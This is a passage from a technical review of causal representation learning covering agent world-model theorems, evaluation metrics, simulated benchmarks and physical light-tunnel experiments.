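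[log p̃(B) − log p(B)] + [log p̃(D | B) − log p(D | B)]

Models that agree on the undisturbed table and on each change alone must then agree on the changes combined. Similarly, if ten treatments interact only in pairs, meaning that the log-density has no terms involving three or more treatments, then the distributions under the 56 combinations of at most two treatments determine the distributions under all 1,024 combinations.

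These results require every setting to give positive density to the same latent states. This rules out clamping the car at 10 cm, and it means that a bright lamp with a far car already occurs in the training distribution, however rarely. Like the noise assumption of Saengkyongam and colleagues, the framework extends predictions to new distributions over the same states. Additive decoders can cover states that never occurred, but they require a much stricter assumption about images.

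### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that any agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The theorem covers agents that make one decision to maximize their expected utility. An agent's *regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable expected utility.

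The required set of shifts is very large. It contains every *local intervention* on the environment's variables, which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Examples are fixing a position, moving an object by 10 cm and flipping a switch. The set also contains random mixtures of these interventions, and cases in which the agent loses some of its inputs. The agent knows which shift has happened. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to detect the shift itself needs at least the same knowledge.

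The theorem restricts the decision task in two ways. First, the decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. Classifying an image satisfies this condition, but steering a robot does not. Second, the best policy must depend on the environment's distribution, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.

For almost all tasks of this kind, optimal choices across all the shifts determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable upstream of the utility. The exceptions need finely tuned parameters, such as ones that make a variable affect the variance of the utility but not its average. If the regret is at most δ rather than zero, the choices determine an approximate model. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may omit arrows that represent weak effects.

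The proof recovers the causal model from the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether the toy car has moved, earning 1 for a correct bet and 0 otherwise. The lamp is now either on or off. When the lamp is on, the car moves with probability 0.8, but the experimenter doesn't know this number. The experimenter announces a mixed shift in which someone switches the lamp on with probability q and otherwise holds the car still. The car then moves with probability 0.8q, so an optimal agent bets on movement only when 0.8q exceeds 0.5, which means q exceeds 0.625. The experimenter varies q, sees the bet change at 0.625 and calculates 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

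Suppose the car moves with probability 0.1 when the lamp is off. The agent then bets against movement, and adding a chance that someone holds the car still would never change its bet. The experimenter instead announces that someone will switch the lamp off with probability q and will otherwise push the car. The car now moves with probability 1 − 0.9q, so the agent stops betting on movement when q exceeds about 0.556, and the experimenter calculates the probability of movement with the lamp off as 1 − 0.5/0.556, or about 0.1. This differs from the 0.8 estimated with the lamp on, so the lamp affects the car, and because causal graphs contain no cycles, the car does not affect the lamp. The experimenter has learned this without measuring the lamp or the car. If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.1, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875 in the test with the lamp on, and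 the estimate of 0.8 can range from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt tested a procedure like this on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden binary variables and measured how the errors in the graph and the probabilities depended on the regret bound.

One objection is that the result is close to circular, because an agent that responds correctly to a description of any intervention is already answering causal questions. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent reveals only one decision, and they find it surprising that this determines the relations among all the hidden variables. Their reply is partly convincing, but the result still depends on the agent handling a broad range of shifts. The theorem does not cover an image classifier that tolerates only new backgrounds, although Richens and Everitt expect that one could extract a less complete causal model from an agent with narrower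 robustness.

The theorem also implies that if causal structure cannot be identified from the training data, robust prediction cannot be guaranteed from them either. For example, suppose a label Y causes the features X, and the learner has unlimited samples of both from one environment. These samples are generally compatible with either causal direction. An algorithm that guaranteed low regret under all shifts in X and Y would reveal the direction, so no such algorithm can exist without further data or assumptions.

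Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An agent with an approximate causal model that includes all common causes can find a policy for any known shift, with regret proportional to the model's error. This is a stronger use of causal knowledge than predicting from direct causes. If a shift adds 3 to Y's equation in the chain V1 → Y → V2, the causal rule has an error of 10. An agent that knows the full model and the shift can predict (V1 + V2 + 3)/2, returning the error to 0.5.

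### Agents that pursue many goals

The restriction to decisions that do not affect the environment excludes most of what people usually call agents. Richens and Everitt expect their proof to extend further, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a 2025 extension to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also study agents that act on their environment, but they vary the goals rather than the environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls below the best possible one. If δ holds for all goals up to depth n, the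 agent's policy determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.03 at depth 501. The proof again uses forced choices. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two incompatible ways to achieve it, and the agent's action shows which is more likely to succeed. For a motor that may fail to start, for instance, the two ways could be to get more than 30 successful starts in 50 attempts or to get at most 30. Varying the threshold then gives an estimate of the motor's reliability.

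In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

This result does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. They construct such an agent whose policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

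A world model in this sense also contains less information than a causal model. It gives the distribution of the next state for each current state and action. Suppose the state consists of brightness and distance, and the lamp affects the car within a single time step. The transition probabilities then describe how the next brightness and distance vary together, and in almost all cases they are compatible with both B → D and D → B. An agent can plan perfectly with these probabilities as long as the mechanisms stay the same. If someone starts holding the car in place, the agent has no basis for predicting whether the lamp will dim. CITRIS avoided this ambiguity by assuming that no effects occur within a time step. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

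### Knowledge without a module

Both agent theorems show that one can calculate a model from the agent's policy, but they don't imply that the agent uses the model in its own calculations. A lookup table with the best bet for every shift would contain the same information about the lamp and the car, but no component of it would correspond to either. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning.

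Richens and Everitt present their result as a theoretical justification for CRL because it shows that strong robustness requires a causal model. The result supports CRL's claim that causal knowledge matters, but not its proposal to learn separate latent variables and mechanisms. The theorem takes the environment's variables as given, and the experimenter in the proof knows what they are. The theorem also applies to a network whose internal coordinates mix brightness and distance so thoroughly that neither is recognizable, as long as the network's decisions are good enough.

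The theorems also don't supply a training method. Richens and Everitt argue that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but they add that this incentive doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. If the training data are compatible with several causal models, the agent cannot learn the right one, however large it is and however strongly the reward favors robustness. It would still need the interventions, data recorded over time or additional assumptions that the identifiability proofs depend on.

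## Experiments on simulated and rendered data

Much of the experimental evidence for causal representation learning (CRL) comes from simulators, because photographs come without a record of the variables that produced them. A rendering program needs the exact position of every object and lamp to draw an image. Researchers can save those values, train a model on the images alone and compare its output with the recorded values. They also choose which variables exist, how they affect one another and which interventions the training data include.

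### The testbeds

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) introduced the dataset Causal3DIdent. Each picture shows one object, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, under a colored spotlight. An invented causal graph links the object's properties to each other and to the surroundings. For example, hares have a hue close to that of the background and the spotlight, to imitate camouflage. The model trains on pairs of pictures, in which the second is either an altered copy of the first (cropped, recolored or rotated) or a new rendering with chosen variables changed.

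Lippe and colleagues turned these scenes into a time series, Temporal Causal3DIdent, to test CITRIS, their method for recordings with known intervention targets. At each step, every variable has a 10% chance of a perfect intervention. They also adapted the video game Pong, with the ball's two coordinates, its direction, the two paddles and the score as variables. Interventions redraw the ball's variables at random but only override a paddle's next move, and none target the score.

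*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these collections, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in 24 scenes. The scenes cover people in rooms, simple physics, robot arms and city traffic. The causal graphs follow physical laws in the physics and robot scenes, and rules such as stopping at red lights in the traffic scenes. The graphs for the pictures of people are arbitrary designs. Users can change gravity, overwrite a spring's stiffness at a chosen frame, or replay a robot's movement from the same starting state.

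| Testbed | Latent variables | Changes the learner can see | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal3DIdent | 11 (object class and ten numbers) | Altered copies, or new renderings with chosen variables changed | Values and graph |
| Temporal Causal3DIdent | 7, some with several dimensions | Random perfect interventions with known targets | Values, graph and targets |
| Interventional Pong | 6 | Interventions on one of five variables at a time | Values, game rules and targets |
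| CausalVerse | 3 to 129, depending on the scene | Configurable, including perfect and imperfect interventions | Values, graph and intervention history |

*CausalWorld* (2020) measures transfer directly. It simulates an open-source robot that manipulates objects, and researchers can intervene on properties of the environment to create families of related tasks. They can then train a robot controller on some tasks and test it on others. A controller can do well on these tests without any causal representation. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) trained its agent on gradually harder tasks, partly to avoid the extra work of identifying such representations.

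### How researchers score recovery

The most common score for separate recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It is the highest average absolute correlation that can be reached by pairing each true variable with one learned coordinate, or *code*.

R² answers a more modest question, namely how well all the codes together predict the true variables, however thoroughly the codes mix them.

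Disentanglement scores also use a prediction model, but they measure which codes it relies on. The best known, DCI-D, equals 1 if each code is important for predicting at most one true variable.

Researchers often evaluate a learned causal graph by its *structural Hamming distance*, the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to obtain the true graph. In the earlier example with a bell, mixing the lamp into the car variable created a false arrow from lamp to bell, a distance of 1. Without the bell, the distance is 0 despite the same mixing, so a correct graph does not prove that the variables are separate.

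Correlated variables can make the MCC misleading. Let a and b have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and suppose an encoder outputs two mixtures:

c1 = 2a + b

c2 = a + 2b

The correlation between a and c1 is (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ), and by symmetry b and c2 have the same correlation. The best pairing therefore gives these scores:

| Correlation ρ between a and b | MCC | R² from both codes |
|---|---|---|
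| 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |

The encoder is the same in every row and does not separate the variables. R² is correctly 1, because (2·c1 − c2)/3 equals a exactly, but it doesn't show the mixing either.

The mixing makes predictions worse once conditions change. With ρ = 0.9, a linear prediction of a from c1 alone has a mean squared error of only 0.02. If someone then sets b to 5 without affecting a, the same rule has an error of about 2.9. If c1 were simply a rescaled version of a, as the MCC of 0.99 might suggest, the error would not have changed.

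Lippe and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring their encoders on test data in which the variables are sampled independently. In the example, this lowers the MCC from 0.99 to 0.89. That is still high for a two-to-one mixture, and even an equal mixture, a + b, would have a correlation of 0.71 with a.

Dependence between variables also inflates R², because related variables predict each other. In a simulation with numerical data, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* trained encoders to keep the variables that stay fixed within a pair ("content") and drop the ones that may change ("style"). The R² for style was 0.07 when style and content were independent and every style variable changed. It rose to 0.80 when variables were correlated within each group and content affected style, while the R² for content stayed at 0.99.

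### When the common scores fail

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores themselves. They built encoders by hand instead of training them, so they knew in advance what each encoder recovered. MCC, R² and DCI-D each failed in at least one ordinary setting.

The first problem was that correlation between the true variables inflates MCC. The paper proves that the MCC of a linear mixture approaches 1 as this correlation does, and in its tests the MCC reached 0.97. DCI-D was instead too low, falling close to 0 for almost any mixing, which makes it hard to tell an encoder that has kept all the information from a useless one.

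An encoder that keeps just one of ten independent variables still gets a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 if the average covers only the matched pairs. Chen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the sum of the correlations by the number of true variables, so MCCs in different papers may be calculated differently.

An encoder can sometimes omit a variable without losing information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely, and an encoder that outputs temperature and current loses nothing. However, none of the tested scores could recognize that a variable like voltage is redundant when it depends on two others at once.

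Extra codes can make the scores too low or too high. If an encoder spreads each variable over several codes, for instance as a sine and a cosine, no single code correlates perfectly with the variable. The MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per variable to about 0.65 with ten, although the variables remained fully recoverable. The DCI-D of an encoder that mixed the variables rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of codes grew.

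Even a random encoder can score well, reaching an MCC of 0.83 in one test with half as many codes as samples. The matching step inflates the score by picking the strongest chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues estimate that noise scores at least on the order of √(2·log m / n) with m codes and n samples. They advise against relying on the MCC once m exceeds a tenth of n, but the size of the inflation depends heavily on n. A test with 64 codes and 500 samples exceeds that limit, yet the formula gives only about 0.13, which could not explain a reported score of 0.9.

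R² was the most reliable of the three scores under correlation, extra linear codes and noise. But it cannot distinguish separate variables from an invertible linear mixture of them, and component-wise identification depends on that distinction. It makes sense to report R² on independently sampled test data, along with the MCC and a random encoder's score. Because Joshi and colleagues used hand-made encoders, their results show how the scores can go wrong but not how often this has happened in published work.

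### Recovery when the data suit the method

On Temporal Causal3DIdent with seven object shapes, CITRIS came close to full recovery. Lippe and colleagues measured how well each group of codes predicted its own variable (ideally an R² of 1) and the other variable it predicted best (ideally 0):

| Method | R² for its own variable | Highest R² for another variable |
|---|---|---|
| CITRIS with a pretrained autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.04 |
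| CITRIS trained in one stage | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Identifiable variational autoencoder, adapted | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| SlowVAE | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The identifiable autoencoder is a fairly strong baseline for CITRIS because it received the same intervention targets, and the scoring favored it by assigning each of its codes to the variable with which it correlated best. The main difference is that CITRIS lets each group of codes depend on only one target. SlowVAE is a weaker baseline because it assumes the variables are independent, which they are not in these data.

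The theorem describes the best possible solution, but meeting its conditions was not enough for ordinary training to get near that solution. CITRIS also trains a small additional network to predict the intervention targets from the codes. In a simpler version of the dataset with only teapots, removing this network lowered the R² of the one-stage method from 0.96 to 0.79.

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, tried to recover the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from two camera views. In their first experiment, they generated data that met all the conditions of a theorem by Varici's group, including two different perfect interventions on each joint. They compared their method with RoboPEPP, a recent supervised system that learns from images labeled with the correct angles. The errors are in squared radians:

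| Joint | CRL, no labels in training | RoboPEPP, 1% of labels | RoboPEPP, 5% of labels | RoboPEPP, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.136 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.237 | 0.134 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.153 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.081 | 0.011 |

The CRL method did worse than RoboPEPP trained with 5% of the labels (about 6,500 poses) on four of the six joints, and its average error was about 30% higher, so Acartürk and colleagues are generous in calling the results comparable. Its typical error on the third joint was about 27 degrees. The method also used 1,000 labeled samples after training to convert its codes into angles, which is close to 1% of the dataset (about 1,300 poses). The conversion only fits a scale and a shift for each joint, so most of the learning happened without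 labels. Still, someone who has 6,500 labeled poses would get a lower average error by training RoboPEPP on them.

Both experiments showed that the variables could be recovered from images, which a purely mathematical result cannot demonstrate. In each case, though, the researchers designed the data to satisfy their own assumptions. Such experiments can show that a method works in its intended setting, but not whether those settings are common outside the simulator.

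The problems also have few variables. CITRIS handled seven, the robot arm had six, and simulated tests of the more general theorems used only two or three. CausalVerse contains scenes with up to 129 variables, but Chen and colleagues compared methods on physics images with three, five or seven.

### Recovery when the data do not suit the method

Ordinary image alterations depart mildly from the theory. Recoloring a picture doesn't change the object's class, so in principle the class should stay in the shared block. On Causal3DIdent, however, encoders trained with recolored pairs scored only 0.42 for the object's class and those trained with large crops scored 0.28, while combining the two alterations gave 0.97. Crops preserve the background's hue, and the encoders trained on crops recovered that hue perfectly but mostly failed to recover the class. The theory requires an encoder that keeps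 everything the two pictures share, but a trained encoder may keep only the shared feature that is easiest to learn.

Chen and colleagues went further and trained four methods on physics images without adapting the data to any of them. The scenes show a ball rolling up a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring and a ray of light bending as it enters inky water. Their averages over the three scenes were:

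| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised network's results show that the images contain the variables and that the architecture can extract them. Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to recognize when two altered copies come from the same image, kept nearly all the information about the variables but did little to separate them. Sufficient Change, which uses labels for the environment each image came from and is meant to recover individual variables, had the best MCC.

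An MCC of 0.43 alongside an R² of 0.97 does not contradict the theory behind contrastive and multiview methods, which guarantees only that they recover blocks of variables. Chen and colleagues cite the interventional theorem of Buchholz and co-authors for their contrastive method, but they implemented a standard image-recognition technique that uses no interventions. The high R² is also hard to interpret, because every method started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the contrastive representation had 512 codes for at most seven variables. A pretrained network might score well without further training, and the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

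The scenes also violate the requirement, found in many identifiability theorems, that every variable have some variation of its own. The spring scene has five latent variables, which are the cylinder's height, radius and mass and the spring's stiffness and compression. Height and radius determine the mass, and mass and stiffness determine the compression, so only three of the five vary freely. Joshi and colleagues found that the scores cannot handle this kind of redundancy, so the MCC for this scene is hard to interpret.

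Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene to test how much the missing assumptions mattered. Sufficient Change requires at least 2k + 1 environments if k dimensions vary between them, but the original scenes had only four camera views. With 40,040 new images and enough views, they report a clear improvement in the method's MCC. When they deliberately broke the assumption by giving the method wrong environment labels for pictures of people, its R² fell to −6.8, which means its predictions were much worse than always guessing the average.

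Videos were even harder. In one study, five methods designed for time series reached an MCC of at most about 0.25 on videos of a falling object and of a robot arm. The best R² was 0.59 for the falling object and 0.65 for the robot arm, so the learned representations lost much of the information about the underlying variables and mixed the variables together.

Acartürk and colleagues had more success in their second experiment, which had the less ambitious goal of getting the information about the joints into a designated block of codes. A controller moved the simulated arm continuously, the other joints moved along with the target joint, and the encoder had more codes than the arm had joints. With a penalty that encourages the information to go into the block, the block's R² for the joint angles was between 0.55 and 0.63. Without it, the R² was 0.23 or 0.33, depending on the number of codes.

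With 32 codes, the penalty raised the block's R² from 0.23 to as much as 0.61, but lowered the R² from all the codes together from 0.77 to 0.67. If the block covers all six joints, a good score shows that the method has separated the joints from leftover image detail, but not that it has separated them from each other.

### Accuracy when conditions change

Few studies measure both recovery and robustness. The CITRIS, CausalVerse and robot-arm experiments tested whether encoders found the right variables, but not whether a predictor built on those variables kept working after a shift. The earliest controlled evidence on that question comes from disentanglement research, which mostly looked for independent factors.

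In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero and co-authors trained autoencoders without certain combinations of factors, then tested whether they could reconstruct images with those combinations. The models reconstructed only the easier cases, regardless of how well they had separated the factors. Giving the decoder the true factors did not solve the problem. Additive decoders are meant to solve it.

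In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble and co-authors introduced correlations between pairs of factors in the training images. The learned codes reproduced the correlation and mixed the two factors, although a small number of labels was enough to correct this. The shift in the data therefore impaired recovery of the factors, a step that comes before robust prediction.

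*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi et al., 2021) reported the most favorable result. The study trained encoders on rendered images of a robotic setup, scored how disentangled their representations were, and tested predictors that used those representations. Better disentanglement correlated with better accuracy when the conditions were new to the predictor but similar images had been used to train the encoder. The advantage largely disappeared when the images were also new to the encoder. A correlation across trained models also doesn't prove that disentanglement caused the better accuracy.

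In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2022), Schott and colleagues tested methods ranging from unsupervised to fully supervised. Each had to infer factors whose values lay outside the training range, and all of them struggled. When only one factor was outside its range, however, the models still inferred the others fairly well. The networks were thus somewhat modular, even though they had not learned a rule that extended to new values.

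In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) test a method that starts from causal structure instead of separate factors. Different causal structures call for different invariances. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the features should have the same distribution in every environment once the label is fixed. If the features cause the label, the prediction of the label from the features should stay the same across environments. The method, SaCRL, measures how badly a representation violates each of three such conditions and mainly enforces the one violated least. It identifies which of three broad structures fits the data, but not the individual latent variables.

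One experiment uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the learner must sort into 0–4 and 5–9. In the two training environments, a digit's color agrees with its label 90% and 80% of the time. In the test environment, it agrees only 10% of the time, so a learner that relies on color will usually be wrong.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 21.3% |
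| VREx (equalizes errors across environments) | 24.3% |
| CIRCE (enforces the correct invariance) | 10.3% |
| SaCRL | 45.2% |

SaCRL had the highest accuracy, but guessing between the two classes would give about 50%. It selected the correct causal structure in 92% of runs but did not become robust. CIRCE is an even clearer example because it had the lowest accuracy, although Behnam and Wang state that it enforces the right condition for this dataset. They attribute its low accuracy to a fixed penalty that could not overcome the color shortcut within the shared training budget.

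They also used three collections of real images, in which a model trains on some visual styles or sources and has to classify images from another. These are not simulated, but they bear on the same question:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competing invariance method | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
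| OfficeHome (65 kinds of everyday objects) | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

The improvements are consistent, but the test favors the method in two ways. Behnam and Wang chose the strength of its penalty using accuracy in the test environment, which would not be available in a real application. They also froze the main image network, a pretrained ResNet-18, which isolates the effect of the training objective but makes ordinary training weaker than it needs to be. When they trained the whole network and held out the photos in PACS, SaCRL reached 95.0%, against 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for invariant risk minimization. Photos are the easiest case for a network pretrained on photos, so this result does not settle whether the gains on sketches and cartoons would persist with full training.

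The PACS results are also weak evidence that causal structure produced the gain. SaCRL selected one structure when the held-out domain was photos or cartoons and another when it was paintings or sketches. In every case, statistical tests rejected even the best-fitting of the three invariances, so Behnam and Wang describe the selected structure as the closest of the three candidates rather than as an identified one.

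## Experiments on physical apparatus

Real images contain flicker, stray reflections and sensor noise that rendered images usually lack. A computer-controlled experiment can capture real images and record the settings that produced them.

### The causal chambers

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two machines they built, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, and they have published the blueprints. In the wind tunnel, two fans push air past barometers, a hatch opens to the outside, and a microphone picks up the noise of the fans and a speaker. It has 32 variables, of which an experimenter can set 21. In the light tunnel, colored light passes through two rotating polarizers towards a camera, with light sensors along the way. It has 41 variables besides the images, of which an experimenter can set 32. An onboard computer runs scripted experiments without supervision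 and can collect millions of measurements or tens of thousands of images a day.

Each chamber comes with a causal graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that setting X changes the distribution of later measurements of Y. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann derived the arrows from physics and their own experiments, then checked them with randomized trials. Commands such as "set red to 200" avoid most of the circularity that Jørgensen and co-authors worry about. The graphs may still be incomplete, because some effects could be too weak to detect and changes in the weather affect all the barometers at once.

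Finding a causal graph for these machines can be hard even when the variables are given. PCMCI+, an established method for time series, did about as well as random guessing on wind-tunnel data of the kind it was designed for.

### The light tunnel's five inputs

The CRL experiments use five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights (R, G and B, each from 0 to 255) and the angles of the two polarizers (θ1 and θ2). A polarizer transmits light that oscillates along its axis. Light leaving the first polarizer is therefore aligned with that polarizer's axis, and how much of it gets through the second depends on the angle between the two. By Malus's law, the share is

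cos²(θ1 − θ2)

When the polarizers' axes are 60 degrees apart, the camera receives cos²(60°) = 0.25 of the light it would receive with parallel axes. Real polarizers leak a little light, which adds a small constant to this formula, so the image is not completely black at 90 degrees. Its hue also shifts because the polarizers dim some colors more than others.

Under Malus's law, the amount of dimming depends only on the difference between the polarizers' angles. Polarizers at 0 and 60 degrees dim the light as much as polarizers at 10 and 70 degrees, so overall brightness is not enough to recover both angles. The missing information is in a faint halo at the edge of the image, where light reflects off the polarizer frames. With the halo included, different inputs give different images, as most identifiability theorems require.

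In other respects the images are simpler than the rendered scenes in the previous section. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the light settings, except in the center of the image, where the camera overexposes. A small neural network can imitate the images convincingly.

### Three methods on real images

Gamella, Bing and Runge used the light tunnel in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* to test three CRL methods, each from a different family. For each method, they made the inputs follow a causal model that satisfied the method's assumptions, so that only the optics and electronics could violate them. They repeated each experiment with noiseless simulated data, using a neural network trained on 108,900 separate images to generate the simulated images and physical formulas to compute the sensor readings.

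A small network was trained on 5,000 labeled images to check that the task was possible. It predicted the five inputs for 500 new images with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on the other. This shows that the images contain the information, but not that CRL methods can recover it, since they have to work without such labels.

The method for interventional data was contrastive CRL, by Buchholz and co-authors. The inputs followed a linear model with Gaussian noise, in one undisturbed environment and five others that each shifted the mean of one input. With 10,000 images per environment, the method had 60,000 images in total. The table gives averages over five random starts, together with the results for CITRIS:

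| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive CRL, errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS, average R² for the matching input | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a different input | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

Contrastive CRL recovered the inputs fairly well from simulated images but not from real ones. Gamella, Bing and Runge scored the graphs generously, keeping exactly as many arrows as the true graph has, which requires knowing the answer. Each wrong arrow, including a reversed one, counted as two errors, one for the false arrow and one for the true arrow it displaced. On simulated images, the method got one arrow wrong in every run. On real images, it got nearly four wrong on average, and the five runs produced very different graphs. Tuning did not help much. The best average recovery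 score across 54 combinations of training settings was 0.36.

The multi-view method, by Yao and others, looks for inputs that several instruments share. Gamella, Bing and Runge divided the tunnel's outputs into four views:

- the camera image, which depends on all five inputs
- the lamp's electric current and the readings of the light sensors in front of the second polarizer, which depend only on the three colors
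- a sensor for the angle θ1
- a sensor for the angle θ2

Comparing the image with the current and light readings should isolate the colors, and comparing it with an angle sensor's readings should isolate that angle. The method recovered the colors, with an R² of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. This was the only success in the study, even though this case violates the theory's assumptions because different color settings can produce similar current and light readings.

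The method failed on both angles, although an angle sensor's reading is almost exactly proportional to the angle. The angle-sensor encoders learned this relation, but the image encoder did not recover the angles. When Gamella, Bing and Runge trained the same image encoder with labels, it predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993, so the network was capable of the task. They suggest that the colors are easier to recover because an image file stores red, green and blue separately, whereas the angles affect the image in a more complicated way.

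CITRIS received a sequence of 100,000 time steps, with labels for the interventions. Red followed a random walk, green moved towards red's previous value, and blue moved towards green's. One polarizer followed a random walk and the other turned towards or away from it, depending on whether blue or red was brighter. At each step, with probability 0.7, the computer set one randomly chosen input to a random value. All effects took one time step, as CITRIS requires.

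The group of codes meant to match each input contained almost no information about it. The groups' high R² for other inputs shows that CITRIS had extracted some information but put it in the wrong groups. CITRIS had done far better on rendered scenes. Gamella, Bing and Runge tried a simpler prior, fewer codes, a fixed assignment of codes to inputs and twice as much training, but none improved the final score.

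### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training on a finite dataset does not get close to the solution its theorem describes. The simulated data help distinguish these explanations because they use the same inputs but replace the real optics with a noise-free function.

Contrastive CRL succeeded on the simulated data and failed on the real data, so something in the real mixing process caused the failure. The other two methods failed on both, with similar scores, so real-world noise cannot be the main reason they failed. Gamella, Bing and Runge think the cause is likely a combination of violated assumptions and poor optimization, but they cannot rule out unsuitable network designs or too little data.

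They attribute the failure of contrastive CRL to noise. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in complicated ways, and the camera also adds noise. The polarizer angles change the relative strength of the two noise sources. Buchholz and co-authors had extended their theorem to noise that is independent of the scene, but in the light tunnel the noise depends on two of the latent variables. The method also has to detect how the latent distribution differs between environments, and noise may hide these differences.

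This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of noise. The simulator also smooths out fine details of the halo, which contains the information about the individual angles. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show whether noise alone makes the method fail.

For CITRIS, noise is an even less likely explanation, because its theory allows for noisy observations. Its training has many interacting parts, and a failure in one, such as an encoder that misses one input, could spoil the rest. Gamella, Bing and Runge suggest a simpler test with only the three colors as inputs, which would remove the hard-to-see angles.

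### Code, corrections and limits

Some of the difficulty was practical. Many CRL methods have no public, documented and tested code, so Gamella, Bing and Runge could choose only from methods whose code was public or available on request. They still needed the original researchers' help to run contrastive CRL and the multi-view method. Small choices in preparing the data had large effects. For example, contrastive CRL failed in early trials when the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean. To rule out mistakes in their setup, Gamella and colleagues reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers before testing the methods on the light tunnel.

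They later published corrections after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multi-view method, and his colleagues. The corrections clarify that the mapping from inputs to images is injective and fix an incorrect statement about the R² used to score the multi-view method. Because the inputs are correlated, even the encoding of the colors predicted θ2 with an R² of about 0.6. The corrected paper still concludes that all three methods failed.

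A computer program, rather than the optics, created the causal relations among the five inputs, such as the dependence of green on red. The study therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function, but not whether natural systems have linear mechanisms, sparse shifts or interventions on single variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge also caution that a method that passes could still fail on other real systems. They consider failure more informative, since a method that cannot handle this simple apparatus will probably have trouble with harder ones. But they tested only one method per family and could not find why two of the three failed, so a better implementation might pass.

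There appears to be no published report of a method that has passed since. Other researchers have used the light tunnel for different tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the sanity-check data to predict how the red light affects a sensor reading, given the green and blue settings. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) combines an incomplete physical model with a neural network to predict the image from the five inputs. Both papers give the model the causal variables, so neither tests whether the model could have found them itself.

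### Prediction when the tunnel changes

The light tunnel can also test robustness separately from recovery. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann predicted the infrared reading of the first light sensor from the tunnel's other numerical variables. A linear model that used only the causes, R, G and B, had the most stable error across environments. Models that also used non-causal variables, such as other sensor readings, were more accurate under the training conditions but became less accurate when an intervention affected those variables. The chain example in the opening section has the same trade-off.

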